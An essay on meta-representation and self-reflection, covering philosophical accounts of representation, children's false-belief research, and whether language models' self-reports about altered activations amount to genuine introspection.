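# Meta-representation and self-reflection: how a mind can represent and assess its own states

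## What it takes for one internal state to represent another

Meta-representation is the capacity to represent a representation, such as by having a thought about a thought or uttering a sentence about another sentence. Self-reflection applies that capacity to one's own mind. A person who believes that the shop closes at six can notice that she believes it, wonder where she got the idea, and drop it. Philosophers have written about this ability for centuries. Developmental psychologists, students of animal behaviour and, more recently, researchers who work on language models have tried to find out who or what has it. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, in his *Introduction* to the papers of a 1997 conference on the subject, notes that the word "metarepresentation" came into common use only in the late 1980s. The idea is much older. The Port-Royal Logic, a seventeenth-century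 French textbook, already had a chapter on the difference between ideas of things and ideas of signs.

To reflect, a person has to form a representation of her own judgement or desire, compare it with something, such as the evidence or a standard she holds, and use the result in her reasoning. The first step is harder to define than it looks. Many states inside a brain or a computer depend on other states inside it, but presumably only some are about those other states, and people disagree over what makes the difference.

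### First-order and second-order representation

Suppose Anna hears a noise on the roof and comes to believe it is raining. Her belief is a first-order representation, meaning that it represents something other than her own representations, in this case the weather. If she also believes that she believes it is raining, she has a second-order representation, or meta-representation, which represents another representation.

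Anna believes that it is raining, and she also believes that she believes it. Different facts make these two beliefs true. If the rain stops and Anna doesn't notice, her belief about the weather becomes false while her belief about her belief stays true. A belief about one's own belief can also be false. Someone may sincerely think she believes that a colleague is reliable while she quietly rechecks everything the colleague does.

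A state can be about oneself without being second-order. Anna's belief that her feet are wet is about Anna, but it isn't second-order because her feet are not representations. Saying "I believe it's raining" doesn't reliably indicate a second-order state either, since people often use those words to talk cautiously about the weather.

A second-order representation can pick out several different things about its object. Jarrold, Carruthers and colleagues, in *Pretend Play*, a paper on whether children's make-believe requires thoughts about thoughts, gather the distinctions that matter. From the psychologist Josef Perner they take the difference between what a representation conveys (its content) and the thing that does the conveying (its medium): a picture and a description can present the same scene. From the philosopher Gregory Currie they take the difference between content and attitude.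 One can believe that there is ice cream in the fridge, wish that there were, or merely suppose it. The psychologist Alan Leslie adds an owner. In his scheme, a child who understands that her mother is pretending represents the mother, the relation of pretending, and what the mother pretends. Applied to Anna, the parts come apart like this:

| Part | In Anna's case | How someone could get it wrong |
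|---|---|---|
| Content | that it is raining | Anna takes herself to believe that it is hailing |
| Attitude | belief | Anna hopes for rain, for the garden's sake, and mistakes the hope for a belief |
| Owner | Anna | Anna remembers a friend's opinion and takes it for her own |
| Physical carrier | some pattern of activity in her brain | A neuroscientist assigns the belief to the wrong group of neurons |

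Ordinary second-order beliefs don't represent the carrier. Anna can have a belief about her belief without knowing which neurons hold it. With artificial systems, researchers often ask about the carrier instead. They ask a program whether somebody has tampered with its internal numbers, and it might answer correctly without grasping what those numbers stood for. Definitions differ on whether that would count as meta-representation. For the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019), any meta-representation refers to the meaning of the representation it is about, so a state that tracked only the carrier would not qualify.

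### Representing a representation as a representation

Someone who uses an old photograph as a bookmark and thinks of it only as a stiff piece of card is thinking about a representation without thinking of it as one. Most writers on the subject define meta-representation so that it excludes this case.

By Perner's definition, as Jarrold and colleagues report it, a representation "represents something as something". The second "something" matters because there is usually more than one way to represent the same thing. Oedipus believes that he is married to Jocasta but does not believe that he is married to his mother, although Jocasta is his mother. An accurate report of his belief therefore has to convey how he represents her as well as whom he represents. In the same way, a meta-representation must represent its object as a representation of something as something. In 1978, the cognitive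 scientist Zenon Pylyshyn put this requirement more briefly as the "ability to represent the representational relation itself".

This requirement rules out mere copies. Jarrold and colleagues give the example of an artist who paints a portrait from a photograph. The artist copies a representation, but the portrait depicts the sitter, not the photograph. To depict the photograph, the artist would have to paint the print, with its border and creases. They use the example against a suggestion they find in Leslie's early work on pretence. Leslie proposed that a child who treats a banana as a telephone first copies her representation of the banana into a protected form, so that the game doesn't corrupt what she knows about bananas. Jarrold and colleagues accept that this may happen, but argue that the copy still represents the banana. Whether a copy represents its original depends on how the system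 uses it.

When children play with mud pies but do not eat them, their behaviour shows only that they keep pretending apart from wanting and act accordingly. It does not show that they know they are pretending or represent their own pretence, because a mind can keep two attitudes separate without having any thought about either. *The rise of the metamind* draws the same distinction with television. A viewer who follows the characters and events is representing what the images represent. She represents the programme as a representation only when she appreciates that it is just television, with bad acting in it.

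Sperber uses the term more widely. He counts mental representations of mental representations (the thought that John believes it will rain), mental representations of public ones (the thought that John said so), and the corresponding utterances about what John believes or said. On this usage, quotations and book reviews are meta-representations. Andrew Whiten, a contributor to the volume Sperber introduces, uses the term more widely still. He credits chimpanzees with a basic form of meta-representation that he calls re-representation, meaning mental representations whose content derives from other mental representations. Deriving from something is a much weaker relation than being about it, and the portrait derives from the photograph in just this way.

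An account of self-reflection needs the strict sense because its later steps depend on it. To ask whether a belief is correct, a person must take it as the sort of thing that could be incorrect, and a bookmark can't be incorrect. Even in the strict sense, Anna's second-order thought is still partly about the weather. Sperber reports the philosopher François Recanati's view that a meta-representation also represents whatever its object represents, so to think "I believe it is raining" is partly to think about rain. He also reports Daniel Dennett's warning that the notion of meta-representation cannot be clearer than the notion of representation, which has shallower and richer senses. Most of the difficulty with computers comes from this range of senses.

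### A state can depend on another without being about it

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It splits the text into words or parts of words and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the ones it receives. The program uses the last layer's numbers to calculate how probable each possible next word is. The numbers a neural network computes between its input and output are called hidden states, or activations. Ordinary users don't see them, but a researcher with access to the program can read them all, and can also change some midway to see how the output changes. Many researchers call hidden states representations because they carry information about the text, such as whether a review is friendly or hostile.

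In a neural network, every hidden state beyond the first layer depends on earlier hidden states. If depending on a state were enough to represent it, every layer after the first would be full of second-order representations, and any two-layer network would be reflecting on itself. Dependence clearly isn't enough in people. Suppose Anna believes that it is raining and concludes that the picnic is off. Her conclusion depends on her belief about the rain, but it is about the picnic. More generally, Perner distinguishes a transition between mental states from a mental state that represents the transition.

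In criticizing recent experiments on language models, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that no one could reproduce from the input alone. The other, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a state that represents something about a first-order representation, for instance that an answer came from guessing. They add that a computation is second-order in this sense only if its content concerns another state or process. Taking a hidden state as input is not enough, since every layer of the network does that.

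The plainest example from Singh and colleagues is a sentiment readout. A model processes a film review, and its hidden states differ according to whether the review is favourable. A simple procedure reads those states and outputs "positive" or "negative". The output depends entirely on the model's internal representation of sentiment. Yet Singh and colleagues observe that nobody takes this to show that the model introspects on that representation, because the output is about the review. If an experimenter relabelled the two outputs "my sentiment representation is positive" and "my sentiment representation is negative", their wording would become second-order, but the mechanism would be the same.

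The other example is harder, because the report really does concern the machine. The norm of a hidden state is its length as a vector:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of the hidden state exceeds a threshold. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 4), so its norm is 5, and the threshold is 7. If a researcher adds the pattern (5, 2), the hidden state becomes (8, 6), its norm rises to 10, and the rule prints the sentence. The report is true, and it meets the condition of privileged access because nobody could have inferred the intervention from the input text alone. If researchers' interventions usually lengthen the vector, the rule will be right most of the time.

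Singh and colleagues hold that this rule detects interventions "through a direct causal pathway" without monitoring the state as such. If the sentence in the rule were changed to "the kettle has boiled", the program would run exactly as before. The original report was about activations only because a person chose words that were. A language model could contain the same arrangement without anyone having written it in, if a feature that responds to large norms happened to raise the probability of the original sentence. In an experiment where alterations and large norms always occur together, the model would behave like a genuine self-monitor on every trial, so its accuracy could not show whether it was one.

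Singh and colleagues' condition applies to one family of views about introspection, on which a system inspects its own first-order states using further states that represent them. Other philosophers think that people know their own minds by ordinary inference, or answer the question "do I believe it's raining?" by looking at the weather. Singh and colleagues regard inferential self-knowledge as easier to attain and don't address it. Their notion is broader than Proust's in one respect, because it requires a state that attributes some property to a first-order representation, and "my normal representation was manipulated" would qualify even though it doesn't mention what the representation meant.

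### Tomasik's triviality argument

Perhaps an internal state needs only to depend on another state to be about it. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes on the ethics of suffering, argues for something close to this in a critique of higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a state is conscious only if the mind reflects on it. The following argument combines remarks scattered across several short passages.

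1. What makes one process a thought about another can't be that it has direct access to it. David Rosenthal, a leading higher-order theorist, excludes what people learn about themselves by conscious inference, such as what a patient finds out in psychoanalysis. But the brain draws inferences all the time without anyone noticing, for example when it makes sense of a misspelled word.
2. It can't be that the process stays inside the head, either. Neurons signal to other neurons; a brain scanner's image sends light to somebody's retina. Both are information processing.
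3. The boundary between a system and its surroundings won't help, because that boundary is fuzzy. We usually say that seeing a cloud is first-order and thinking "I see a cloud" is second-order. Count the cloud as part of an "extended mind", and the cloud's movement becomes the first-order process, seeing it the second-order one, and thinking about seeing it the third.
4. What remains is that the earlier event influences the later one.
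5. So wherever event A influences event B, we could call B a higher-order thought about A, and self-reflection of a trivial sort happens everywhere.

Tomasik says his conclusion depends on how one defines self-reflection. He wants to persuade higher-order theorists that what counts as self-reflection is a matter of degree, not to prove that puddles self-reflect.

The points about inference and brain scans seem right, though limited. A signal isn't special because it stays within a skull, and a person who learned about her own beliefs from a scanner would have second-order beliefs like any others. The cloud example is less convincing. A second-order state must represent another representation. Redrawing the boundary of the mind changes whose states these are, but it doesn't make the cloud a representation, so seeing the cloud is still not a second-order state. Tomasik could reply with a framing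 he does offer, that the cloud's movement is itself a thought about the earlier events that caused it. But this assumes that effects are about their causes, which is the claim the cloud example was meant to support.

The argument rests on its fourth step, which treats influence as all that is left once three other candidates are ruled out. But the list omits two candidates. The first is the possibility of error, which a representation has and an effect as such lacks. If wet pavement is about whatever wetted it, then on a dry day with a sprinkler running it is about the sprinkler, and it is never wrong. Anna's belief that she believes something can be false, so it can't simply be about whatever caused it. The second is what the system does with the later state. Tomasik comes near to this when he suggests that even a pain-sensing neuron makes a very simple judgement about damaged tissue. He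 concludes that judgements differ from other processes only in their degree of complexity. Whether he is right depends on whether the system's use of a state can supply a distinction that physics doesn't.

The argument also applies to first-order representation. If every effect is about its cause, then a puddle is about rain just as much as the belief that it is raining is. To answer the argument, a theorist of reflection needs only what any theorist of representation needs, which is an account of what distinguishes representations from other effects.

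### What calling something a representation has to explain

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" far too freely. In his view, a state that responds reliably to a stimulus and then influences other states is a relay. To call it a representation, researchers have to show that it functions as one. Ramsey names this the job description challenge.

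In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares the word "representation" to "pump", since both name something with a job. If a biologist calls a structure in a cell a pump but says it pumps by absorbing a certain chemical, the structure isn't a pump. Pumps move material from one place to another, and this structure sounds more like a sponge. Likewise, anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it does the job of representing. In particular, the state's content must be relevant to what it does.

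Ramsey separates the question of what makes a state serve as a representation from the question of how it gets its content. A compass needle has its content because its position depends on magnetic north. It serves as a representation because a traveller consults it to find her way. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that the compass was for navigation. There is no traveller inside a brain or a network to consult its states, so their role as representations is much harder to specify.

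Ramsey also says the useful question is whether describing a physical system in representational terms helps explain it, which is different from whether such a description is possible or necessary. It is always possible, since even a rock can be described as acting on a belief that it ought to sit very still, but never necessary, since we can always describe the system in terms of atoms and forces instead. This is a good answer to Tomasik. That we *could* call B a thought about A shows only that the description is possible, which would be true whatever A and B were.

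Singh and colleagues apply the challenge to self-report, using as a comparison a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes because its two bonded metals expand at different rates. Saying that the strip represents temperature adds little to describing how it bends, unless some system uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature. The same applies to the norm rule. Once we know that a norm above 7 triggers the sentence, we know why the sentence appears. Adding that the rule represents the hidden state as altered does not help us predict anything new.

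Ramsey thinks that classical theories of the mind as a manipulator of symbols can meet this challenge, because their symbols serve as parts of an inner model of the world. He thinks that much of neuroscience, and the neural-network models of his day, cannot. He objects to what he calls the receptor notion. As Akagi (2018) summarises it in *Representation Re-construed*, a state represents a condition if that condition regularly and reliably causes it. By this standard, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges represent edges and the frog's fly-detecting cells represent flies, but a Venus flytrap also represents its prey. If Ramsey's verdict on neural networks also applied to language models, their hidden states would contain no first-order representations for second-order ones to represent.

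Mark Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, agrees that reliable causation isn't sufficient for representation but denies that Ramsey has shown the edge-detecting cells to be mere relays. Researchers understand those cells as parts of a wider model of the world, in which the cells' activity stands in for edges. That model explains why the animal's inferences succeed. A receptor can therefore count as a representation because of its role in a larger explanation. Akagi, in the full paper, instead keeps the receptor notion but applies it only to systems that people construe as organisms. For a language model, that reply seems less helpful than Sprevak's, because the answer would depend more on how we view the program than on what happens inside it. By Sprevak's reasoning, activations have a claim to be first-order representations if we can explain the model's success at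 some task only by assuming that they stand in for features of the text. A second-order representation would then have to help explain something that the first-order ones leave unexplained.

### Function and use

On Fred Dretske's account, which both Ramsey and Sprevak discuss, a state represents a condition if it depends on that condition and the system came to include the state because of that dependence. This history gives the state a purpose, which causation alone does not. The account rules out most of Tomasik's cases. Rain causes puddles, for example, but no system came to include puddles because it needed a way to keep track of rain.

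Dretske's requirement does not rule out the norm rule. Someone wrote the rule because large norms go with alterations, so it meets the requirement. Training could produce the same result in a network by rewarding correct reports of tampering and so strengthening a feature that responds to large norms. But being selected as a relay does not make something a representation. Ramsey's own counterexample, in Sprevak's summary, is the firing pin of a gun. The gunsmith puts the pin there because it reliably carries the pull of the trigger to the cartridge, and nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger.

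Ramsey considers a reading of Ruth Millikan's account on which a state functions as a representation when something consumes it as a sign of some condition. It is right to focus on how a state is used, but Ramsey objects that we are never told what consumption amounts to inside a head. He also notes that Millikan seems willing to treat even the flow of adrenalin in a threatening situation as something close to a representation.

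Ward (2026) sets a more definite requirement for directive states, which direct a system's behaviour. He counts such a state as a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviours. The requirement extends naturally to reports about oneself. Under the norm rule, a high norm does nothing except cause a sentence to be printed. Anna's belief that she believes it is raining has no such fixed effect. She can mention it, doubt it, or keep it to herself, depending on what else she thinks and wants. Of these accounts, those based on how a state is used come closest to distinguishing Anna from the rule.

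### What would count as evidence

Singh and colleagues concede that they have no criterion for directly testing for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They don't try to settle that disagreement. Instead, they propose a default assumption and three kinds of evidence that would count against it. They assume that if the circuit behind a self-report is not significantly different from the circuits behind ordinary reports, there is no reason to credit the system with introspection. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the system introspects, but it doesn't show that the capacity is absent.

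One kind of evidence that one internal state represents another is that it generalises in the way its proposed content predicts. If a pattern in a network's hidden states represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to various kinds of abnormality. An experimenter who found the pattern by adding one sort of vector could test this by injecting random noise or deleting a layer's output. A pattern that responds only to long vectors at one layer might still represent something, but only a property of that layer. Such evidence is comparatively easy to collect, but it does more to establish which content a state would have than to show that it has any.

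How the state is used is stronger evidence. Singh and colleagues want to see later processes treat it as information about the model's own processing, for calibration, hedging or control. A model might lower its stated confidence when the pattern is active, or discard an intermediate result and start again. If it did all these things, reading the pattern as "something has gone wrong in my processing" would explain why such different effects have a common source, which would begin to answer Ramsey's challenge. Varied effects are not conclusive, though, because one signal can drive several relays, and adrenalin also has many effects at once. It would be better evidence if the model lowered its confidence only in answers that passed through the disturbed processing.

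The remaining kind of evidence separates a state's content from the cue that triggers it. In the earlier example, the hidden state was (3, 4), with norm 5, and the threshold was 7. If an unusual input sentence produces the state (8, 6), the norm is 10 and the rule prints its sentence, which is false because nobody has altered the activations. If a researcher instead adds (1, −1) to the original state, the result is (4, 3), whose norm is still 5, so the rule prints nothing even though the activations have been altered. In both cases the rule responds to the norm, not the intervention. A system that got both cases right would at least be tracking what its report is about.

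Even that would leave room for doubt, and Singh and colleagues describe this sort of evidence as defeasible. A network might recognise interventions by some subtler signature than the norm, which would make it a better detector but not a monitor. Conversely, a real monitor could represent what its states contain but not where they came from, and would then fail any test of their origin. No single test is conclusive, but together they provide stronger evidence, especially when a network uses a state selectively and doesn't rely on any single cue.

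Describing Anna as representing her own belief can help explain her behaviour. Suppose she believes that it is raining, notices that her only evidence is the noise on the roof, remembers that the roofers were due this morning, and goes to the window. Her belief that it is raining would explain reaching for an umbrella, but not going to the window, which makes sense if she is treating that belief as something that may be mistaken. A sceptic can still say that Anna has only become less certain about the weather and wants more evidence, without thinking about her belief at all. It is hard to tell from that one action which account is right. The sceptic's account is harder to defend if Anna then works out what else she had concluded from the noise, that the washing is wet and the picnic is off, and withdraws those conclusions for the same reason.

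## Forming a second-order representation and reasoning with it

Suppose Anna believes that her well water is safe to drink, because a laboratory once sent her a clean test result. Years later she reads that the laboratory invented many of its results. She stops drinking the water until she can get another test. If she reaches this decision by reflection, she takes four steps.

1. She forms a second-order representation. She notices that she believes the water is safe, and that the laboratory's result is her only reason.
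2. She holds this apart from the first-order belief. While she examines the belief, she doesn't use it as a premise.
3. She compares the belief with the evidence, and asks whether anything supports it that didn't come from the laboratory.
4. She revises or acts. She gives up the belief, along with what she had concluded from it (that the baby can drink the water), and books a test.

In the second step, Anna also has to avoid adopting the opposite belief, that the water is contaminated, because an invented result is no evidence for it.

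Anna can fail at any one of these steps and still be capable of the other three. She may have forgotten where she learned that the water was safe, so the newspaper story seems to have nothing to do with her well. If her husband reminds her of the test, she can manage the rest. A failure to hold the belief apart is harder to spot. Anna might think, "They made up a lot of results, but they got mine right, because the water is safe," which uses the belief to check itself. Or she might compare her belief with the wrong thing, and be reassured that her neighbours also think the groundwater they share is safe, when they relied on the same laboratory. Finally, she may conclude that she has no reason to trust the water and still pour the baby a glass of it out of habit.

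The four steps describe what the philosopher Tyler Burge calls critical reasoning, in which a person thinks about her reasons as reasons. People can also change their minds without these steps, as Anna would if the story merely made her uneasy about the water.

Psychologists have learned most about the first two steps, largely by asking young children what other people believe. Answering requires meta-representation but not self-reflection. Still, like Anna, the child has to represent a belief and keep it separate from what she herself thinks is true.

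### False beliefs, other people's and one's own

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published what became the standard test. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Most four- and five-year-olds choose the cupboard, but most three-year-olds choose the drawer, and too consistently to be guessing.

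Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of this false-belief task and its variants, with 591 experimental conditions between them. For their main analysis they kept the 362 best-controlled conditions in which children judged somebody else's belief. On average, 98 per cent of the children's answers to the control questions were right, so they rarely failed because they had lost track of the story. A simple equation fits the results:

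ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

Here p is the proportion of correct answers. The left side is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, which happens at 44 months. Each further year nearly triples the odds of a correct answer, so children of 56 months get about 75 per cent right. Children of 41 months or younger did reliably worse than chance, and those of 48 months or older did reliably better. The ages varied somewhat by country, but children everywhere followed the same course, including Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua speakers in Peru.

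The deceptive-box task, which Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington used in 1988, comes closer to self-reflection. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a familiar brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, closes it, and asks what the child thought was inside when she first saw it. Around 70 per cent of three-year-olds say "pencils", misreporting a belief they had stated moments earlier.

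Children might misreport their earlier beliefs because they forget, or because they misunderstand questions about the past. To check, Gopnik and Astington changed the contents of a toy house in front of the child and asked what had been in it at first. Children who could answer that question still misreported their earlier belief. Wellman and colleagues discuss a subtler objection from the psychologist Paul Harris, that remembering a past thought may be harder than remembering a past event because the child has to set aside what she now knows to be true. If Harris is right, the task shows little about whether children can report their current beliefs. It is still relevant to reflection, since Anna can't trace a belief to its source without recalling something about her earlier state of mind.

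Researchers disagreed early on over whether children find their own false beliefs easier to understand than other people's. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 conditions about the child's own belief with 118 similar conditions about another person's, and found no significant difference. They took this as a problem for the view that we understand other minds by drawing on a prior understanding of our own. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, repeated the comparison with 91 papers and datasets and found a small but significant interaction with age. Three-year-olds did slightly better on their own earlier beliefs, and older children did slightly better on other people's. The same pattern appeared among more than 1,200 children tested by a single laboratory. The interaction explains only about one per cent of the variation in scores, so age matters far more than whose belief it is.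 Even so, it doesn't fit neatly with either of two accounts. If children learned at about four to apply one general concept of belief to everyone, the two questions should be equally hard at every age. If they always understood themselves first, older children wouldn't do better on other people's beliefs.

### Leslie's two mechanisms

A three-year-old's wrong answer might mean that she can't form the thought "Maxi believes the chocolate is in the cupboard", or that she can form it but something stops her from selecting it. Alan Leslie has argued for the second explanation since the early 1990s. In *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (2000), he assigns forming the thought and selecting it to two separate mechanisms.

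The theory of mind mechanism forms representations of people's attitudes. Each representation specifies an owner, an attitude, its content and an "anchor", the piece of the world that the attitude concerns. When a mother talks into a banana as if it were a telephone, the banana is the anchor. The content is decoupled, so a child who represents her mother's pretence doesn't start to believe that the banana is a telephone. The same format works for beliefs, and for the child's own attitudes if she enters herself as the owner.

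The other mechanism, selection processing, chooses among possible contents. Most everyday beliefs are true, so the best first guess about what someone believes is whatever is actually the case. Leslie thinks the mind makes this guess by default. To answer correctly about Maxi, a child has to inhibit "the chocolate is in the drawer" and select "the chocolate is in the cupboard" instead. Three-year-olds are poor at inhibition of many kinds. On this account, they manage the first of the four steps, forming a second-order representation of Maxi's belief, but fail at the second because they use their own view of the facts as its content.

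Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) describe the first mechanism as modular, roughly a specialised process that runs on its own, and the second as open to learning. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (2006) notes that, in addition to both mechanisms, a child needs language and working memory to follow the story.

Leslie's most distinctive evidence comes from children who already pass the standard task. In an experiment with Pamela Polizzi, four-year-olds heard about Sally, who has a piece of fish to put away. She knows a sick kitten is in one of two containers, and she doesn't want to put the fish there because eating it might make the kitten worse. While she is out, the kitten moves to the other container. The experimenter asks where Sally thinks the kitten is, and then where she will put the fish. Sally will avoid the container she thinks the kitten is in, so she will put the fish in the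 one where the kitten now is. Only 38 per cent of the children predicted this, although those who failed had just said correctly where Sally thought the kitten was. When Sally's belief about the kitten was true, 15 out of 16 children correctly predicted where she would put the fish.

These children formed the right second-order representation and put it into words, but seconds later they couldn't reason with it. They were like a pupil who works out 2 + 2 but has to start over when asked to add 1. Leslie's explanation is that predicting what Sally will do requires two inhibitions, one because her belief is false and one because she wants to avoid the kitten.

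Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), in *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'*, compare two ways the inhibitions might combine. They might operate at once and cancel each other out, leaving the child's attention on the kitten's real location, where it started. Or they might operate in turn, so that attention has to return to a location the mind has already suppressed. Adding a third, empty box makes the two models predict different answers. Sally could now put the fish either with the kitten or in the third box, so either answer is correct. Children should favour the kitten's real location if the inhibitions cancel out, and the third box if that location remains suppressed. Of the six-year-olds who had passed the two-box version, 93 per cent chose the kitten's real location, while adults prefer the third box.

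The bias is hard to explain by children acquiring a concept of belief at about four, since both answers are equally correct for anyone who has that concept. So the experiment gives good support to the idea that children select contents by inhibition, but much less to Leslie's claim about three-year-olds, because older children might use such a process on a concept that younger ones don't yet have.

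### Perner's account of what younger children lack

Perner holds that three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they have no concept of representation. They know that people want and see things, and can predict a good deal from that. But they understand minds as connected to situations, and don't grasp that a person acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. Such a child reasons that Maxi wants the chocolate and that the chocolate is in the drawer, so he will go to the drawer. On Perner's account, beliefs don't enter into her reasoning, whereas Leslie supposes that she attributes a true belief to Maxi by default. At about four she comes to understand that Maxi represents the chocolate as being in the cupboard. Before then, on this view, she fails because she can't form the second-order representation, not because she has trouble reasoning with it.

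This stems from a disagreement about what it takes to have a concept. Perner thinks that someone who doesn't know beliefs can misrepresent doesn't have the concept of belief. Leslie, as Sperber summarises him, thinks a concept can be "locked to" beliefs in the world before its owner has any theory about them. Leslie and colleagues compare this to colour vision, which gives a child the idea of red without her having to discover what colour is. Perner and Leslie could therefore agree that a three-year-old has a mental symbol that responds to people's beliefs and still disagree about whether she has meta-representation. If meta-representation requires representing something *as* a representation, Leslie's child has it only if she at least implicitly treats beliefs as things that can be false. Leslie and colleagues think she does, and say that false beliefs are hard for her but "already conceivable".

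Perner's claim concerns representations in general, so it should also apply to photographs. Deborah Zaitchik tested this in 1990. In her task, a child photographs a toy cat on a chair, then the experimenter lays the picture face down and moves the cat to a bed. When asked where the cat is in the photograph, three-year-olds typically say the bed and four-year-olds say the chair, as Perner would expect. But Leslie sees a problem for Perner in the fact that children found photographs no easier than beliefs. Children can hold photographs and talk about them with their parents, but they can't see beliefs. If children have to work out for themselves what representations are, they should understand the visible ones first.

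In a 1985 study by Leslie, Simon Baron-Cohen and Uta Frith, 20 per cent of autistic children, with an average age of about 12, passed a false-belief task, compared with 85 per cent of typically developing four-year-olds and 86 per cent of children with Down syndrome. But when Leslie and Laila Thaiss gave autistic children the photograph task, their performance was almost perfect. Leslie concludes that autistic children have the inhibition and memory that both tasks require, but that their mechanism for representing attitudes is impaired.

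If the two tasks are parallel, this is strong evidence that understanding beliefs takes more than a general concept of representation. But they may not be. The photograph of the cat on the chair is out of date but not wrong, since it correctly shows where the cat was when the child pressed the button, whereas Maxi is wrong about where his chocolate is now. Someone might therefore pass the photograph task without understanding misrepresentation. In that case, the results with autistic children would not count against Perner's view, but three-year-olds' failure with photographs would no longer support it.

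### Making the task easier

If three-year-olds have the concept of belief and lack only the inhibition needed to use it, they should succeed when experimenters lower the demand for inhibition. Luca Surian and Leslie lowered it by adding one word to the usual question. They asked children of about three years and nine months where Sally would look *first* for a marble that Ann had moved in her absence. Only 30 per cent passed with the usual question, compared with 83 per cent with the new one. To test whether children had taken "first" as a hint to name the marble's first location, Surian and Leslie told other children a version in which Sally watched Ann move the marble. In that version, 83 per cent correctly said that she would look in the new place. The extra word helped children of this age to take Sally's belief into account. It helped typically developing children of three years and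 five months less, and it did not help autistic children.

Wellman and colleagues examined many such changes across the literature. Suppose a group of children would be right half the time on an ordinary version of the task.

| Change to the task | Effect on the odds of a correct answer | Score that would have been 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the object in order to trick Maxi | × 1.90 | 66% |
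| The child helps to move it | × 1.96 | 66% |
| The object is gone, for instance because someone ate the chocolate | × 2.17 | 68% |

Removing the object should be the most important change for Leslie's account, since no real location then competes for the child's attention. It helped children of every age about equally, but brought the youngest only up to chance. Even when Wellman and colleagues combined the most helpful features in a statistical model, the model predicted above-chance performance only from 40 months. They conclude that children's understanding of belief really does change. They argue that if hard tasks had merely hidden an existing ability, easier tasks should have helped the youngest children most and lifted them above chance.

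The first half of that argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a child's score, on the logarithmic scale of the equation above, equals her capacity for inhibition minus the inhibition the task demands. If her capacity improves steadily with age, an easier task will raise her score by the same amount at three as at five. The scores for easier and harder tasks will then form parallel lines when plotted against age, as Wellman and colleagues found, even if no child gains a new concept. This may be part of why Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, called the meta-analysis methodologically useful but denied that it leads to any theoretical progress about the mechanisms involved.

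The chance-level scores are more of a problem for Leslie. Once the chocolate is gone, nothing should stop a three-year-old who understands Maxi's belief from naming the cupboard. Leslie could reply that the child now assumes by default that Maxi believes the chocolate is gone, so she has no place to name and picks one at random. That fits the results, but if he can always find some remaining demand for inhibition, no failure by a young child could count against his theory.

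The link with inhibition doesn't decide between the accounts either. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes reviewed 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between false-belief understanding and executive function, the group of abilities that includes inhibition, planning and flexible attention. Children may need inhibition to use a concept they already have. Or, as Wellman and colleagues suggest, children who can't look past the facts in front of them may seldom think about minds, and so take longer to acquire the concept.

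*Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* develops the idea that many four- and five-year-olds pass by a shortcut, without working out what Maxi believes. They reason that Maxi didn't see the chocolate move, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will get it wrong. With only two places to choose from, getting it wrong means looking in the cupboard. An experimenter can test for this by adding a third place where the chocolate has never been. Only a child who represents Maxi's belief then has a reason to choose the cupboard over the new place. If many children do take the shortcut, then four is too early an age for the change Perner describes, and the 44-month midpoint measures something other than that change.

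### Infants, and the two-systems proposal

Leslie's account would be much stronger if much younger children understood false beliefs when tested without questions. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) describe two ways to test this. In anticipatory-looking tasks, researchers record where a child looks just before a character acts. In violation-of-expectation tasks, they measure how long an infant looks at an event, on the assumption that infants look longer at what surprises them. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used the second method with 15-month-olds. The infants looked longer when an actor searched for an object in a place that didn't match her belief, whether the belief was true or false. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argue from such results that children may be able to attribute false beliefs long before they are four.

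Attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues published a preregistered attempt to replicate four well-known anticipatory-looking tasks using the original materials and procedures. Researchers also use these tasks with adults. The team could reliably reproduce only one of the four effects, and it disappeared when they removed confounding features of the task. Some laboratories have reproduced violation-of-expectation results with infants, and others have failed. The infant findings are therefore too uncertain to settle the dispute between Leslie and Perner. The failed replications don't show that infants lack the ability, since a measure of looking can be too noisy to detect it.

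Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that the infants and the four-year-olds might both succeed, but by different means. They suggest that people have two systems for keeping track of what others believe. One develops early and works quickly, with little effort. It records where an agent last encountered an object, which they call a registration, and predicts that the agent will act as if the object were still there. It doesn't represent beliefs as such. The other system develops later, demands memory and attention, and represents beliefs proper, with contents that can be true or false.

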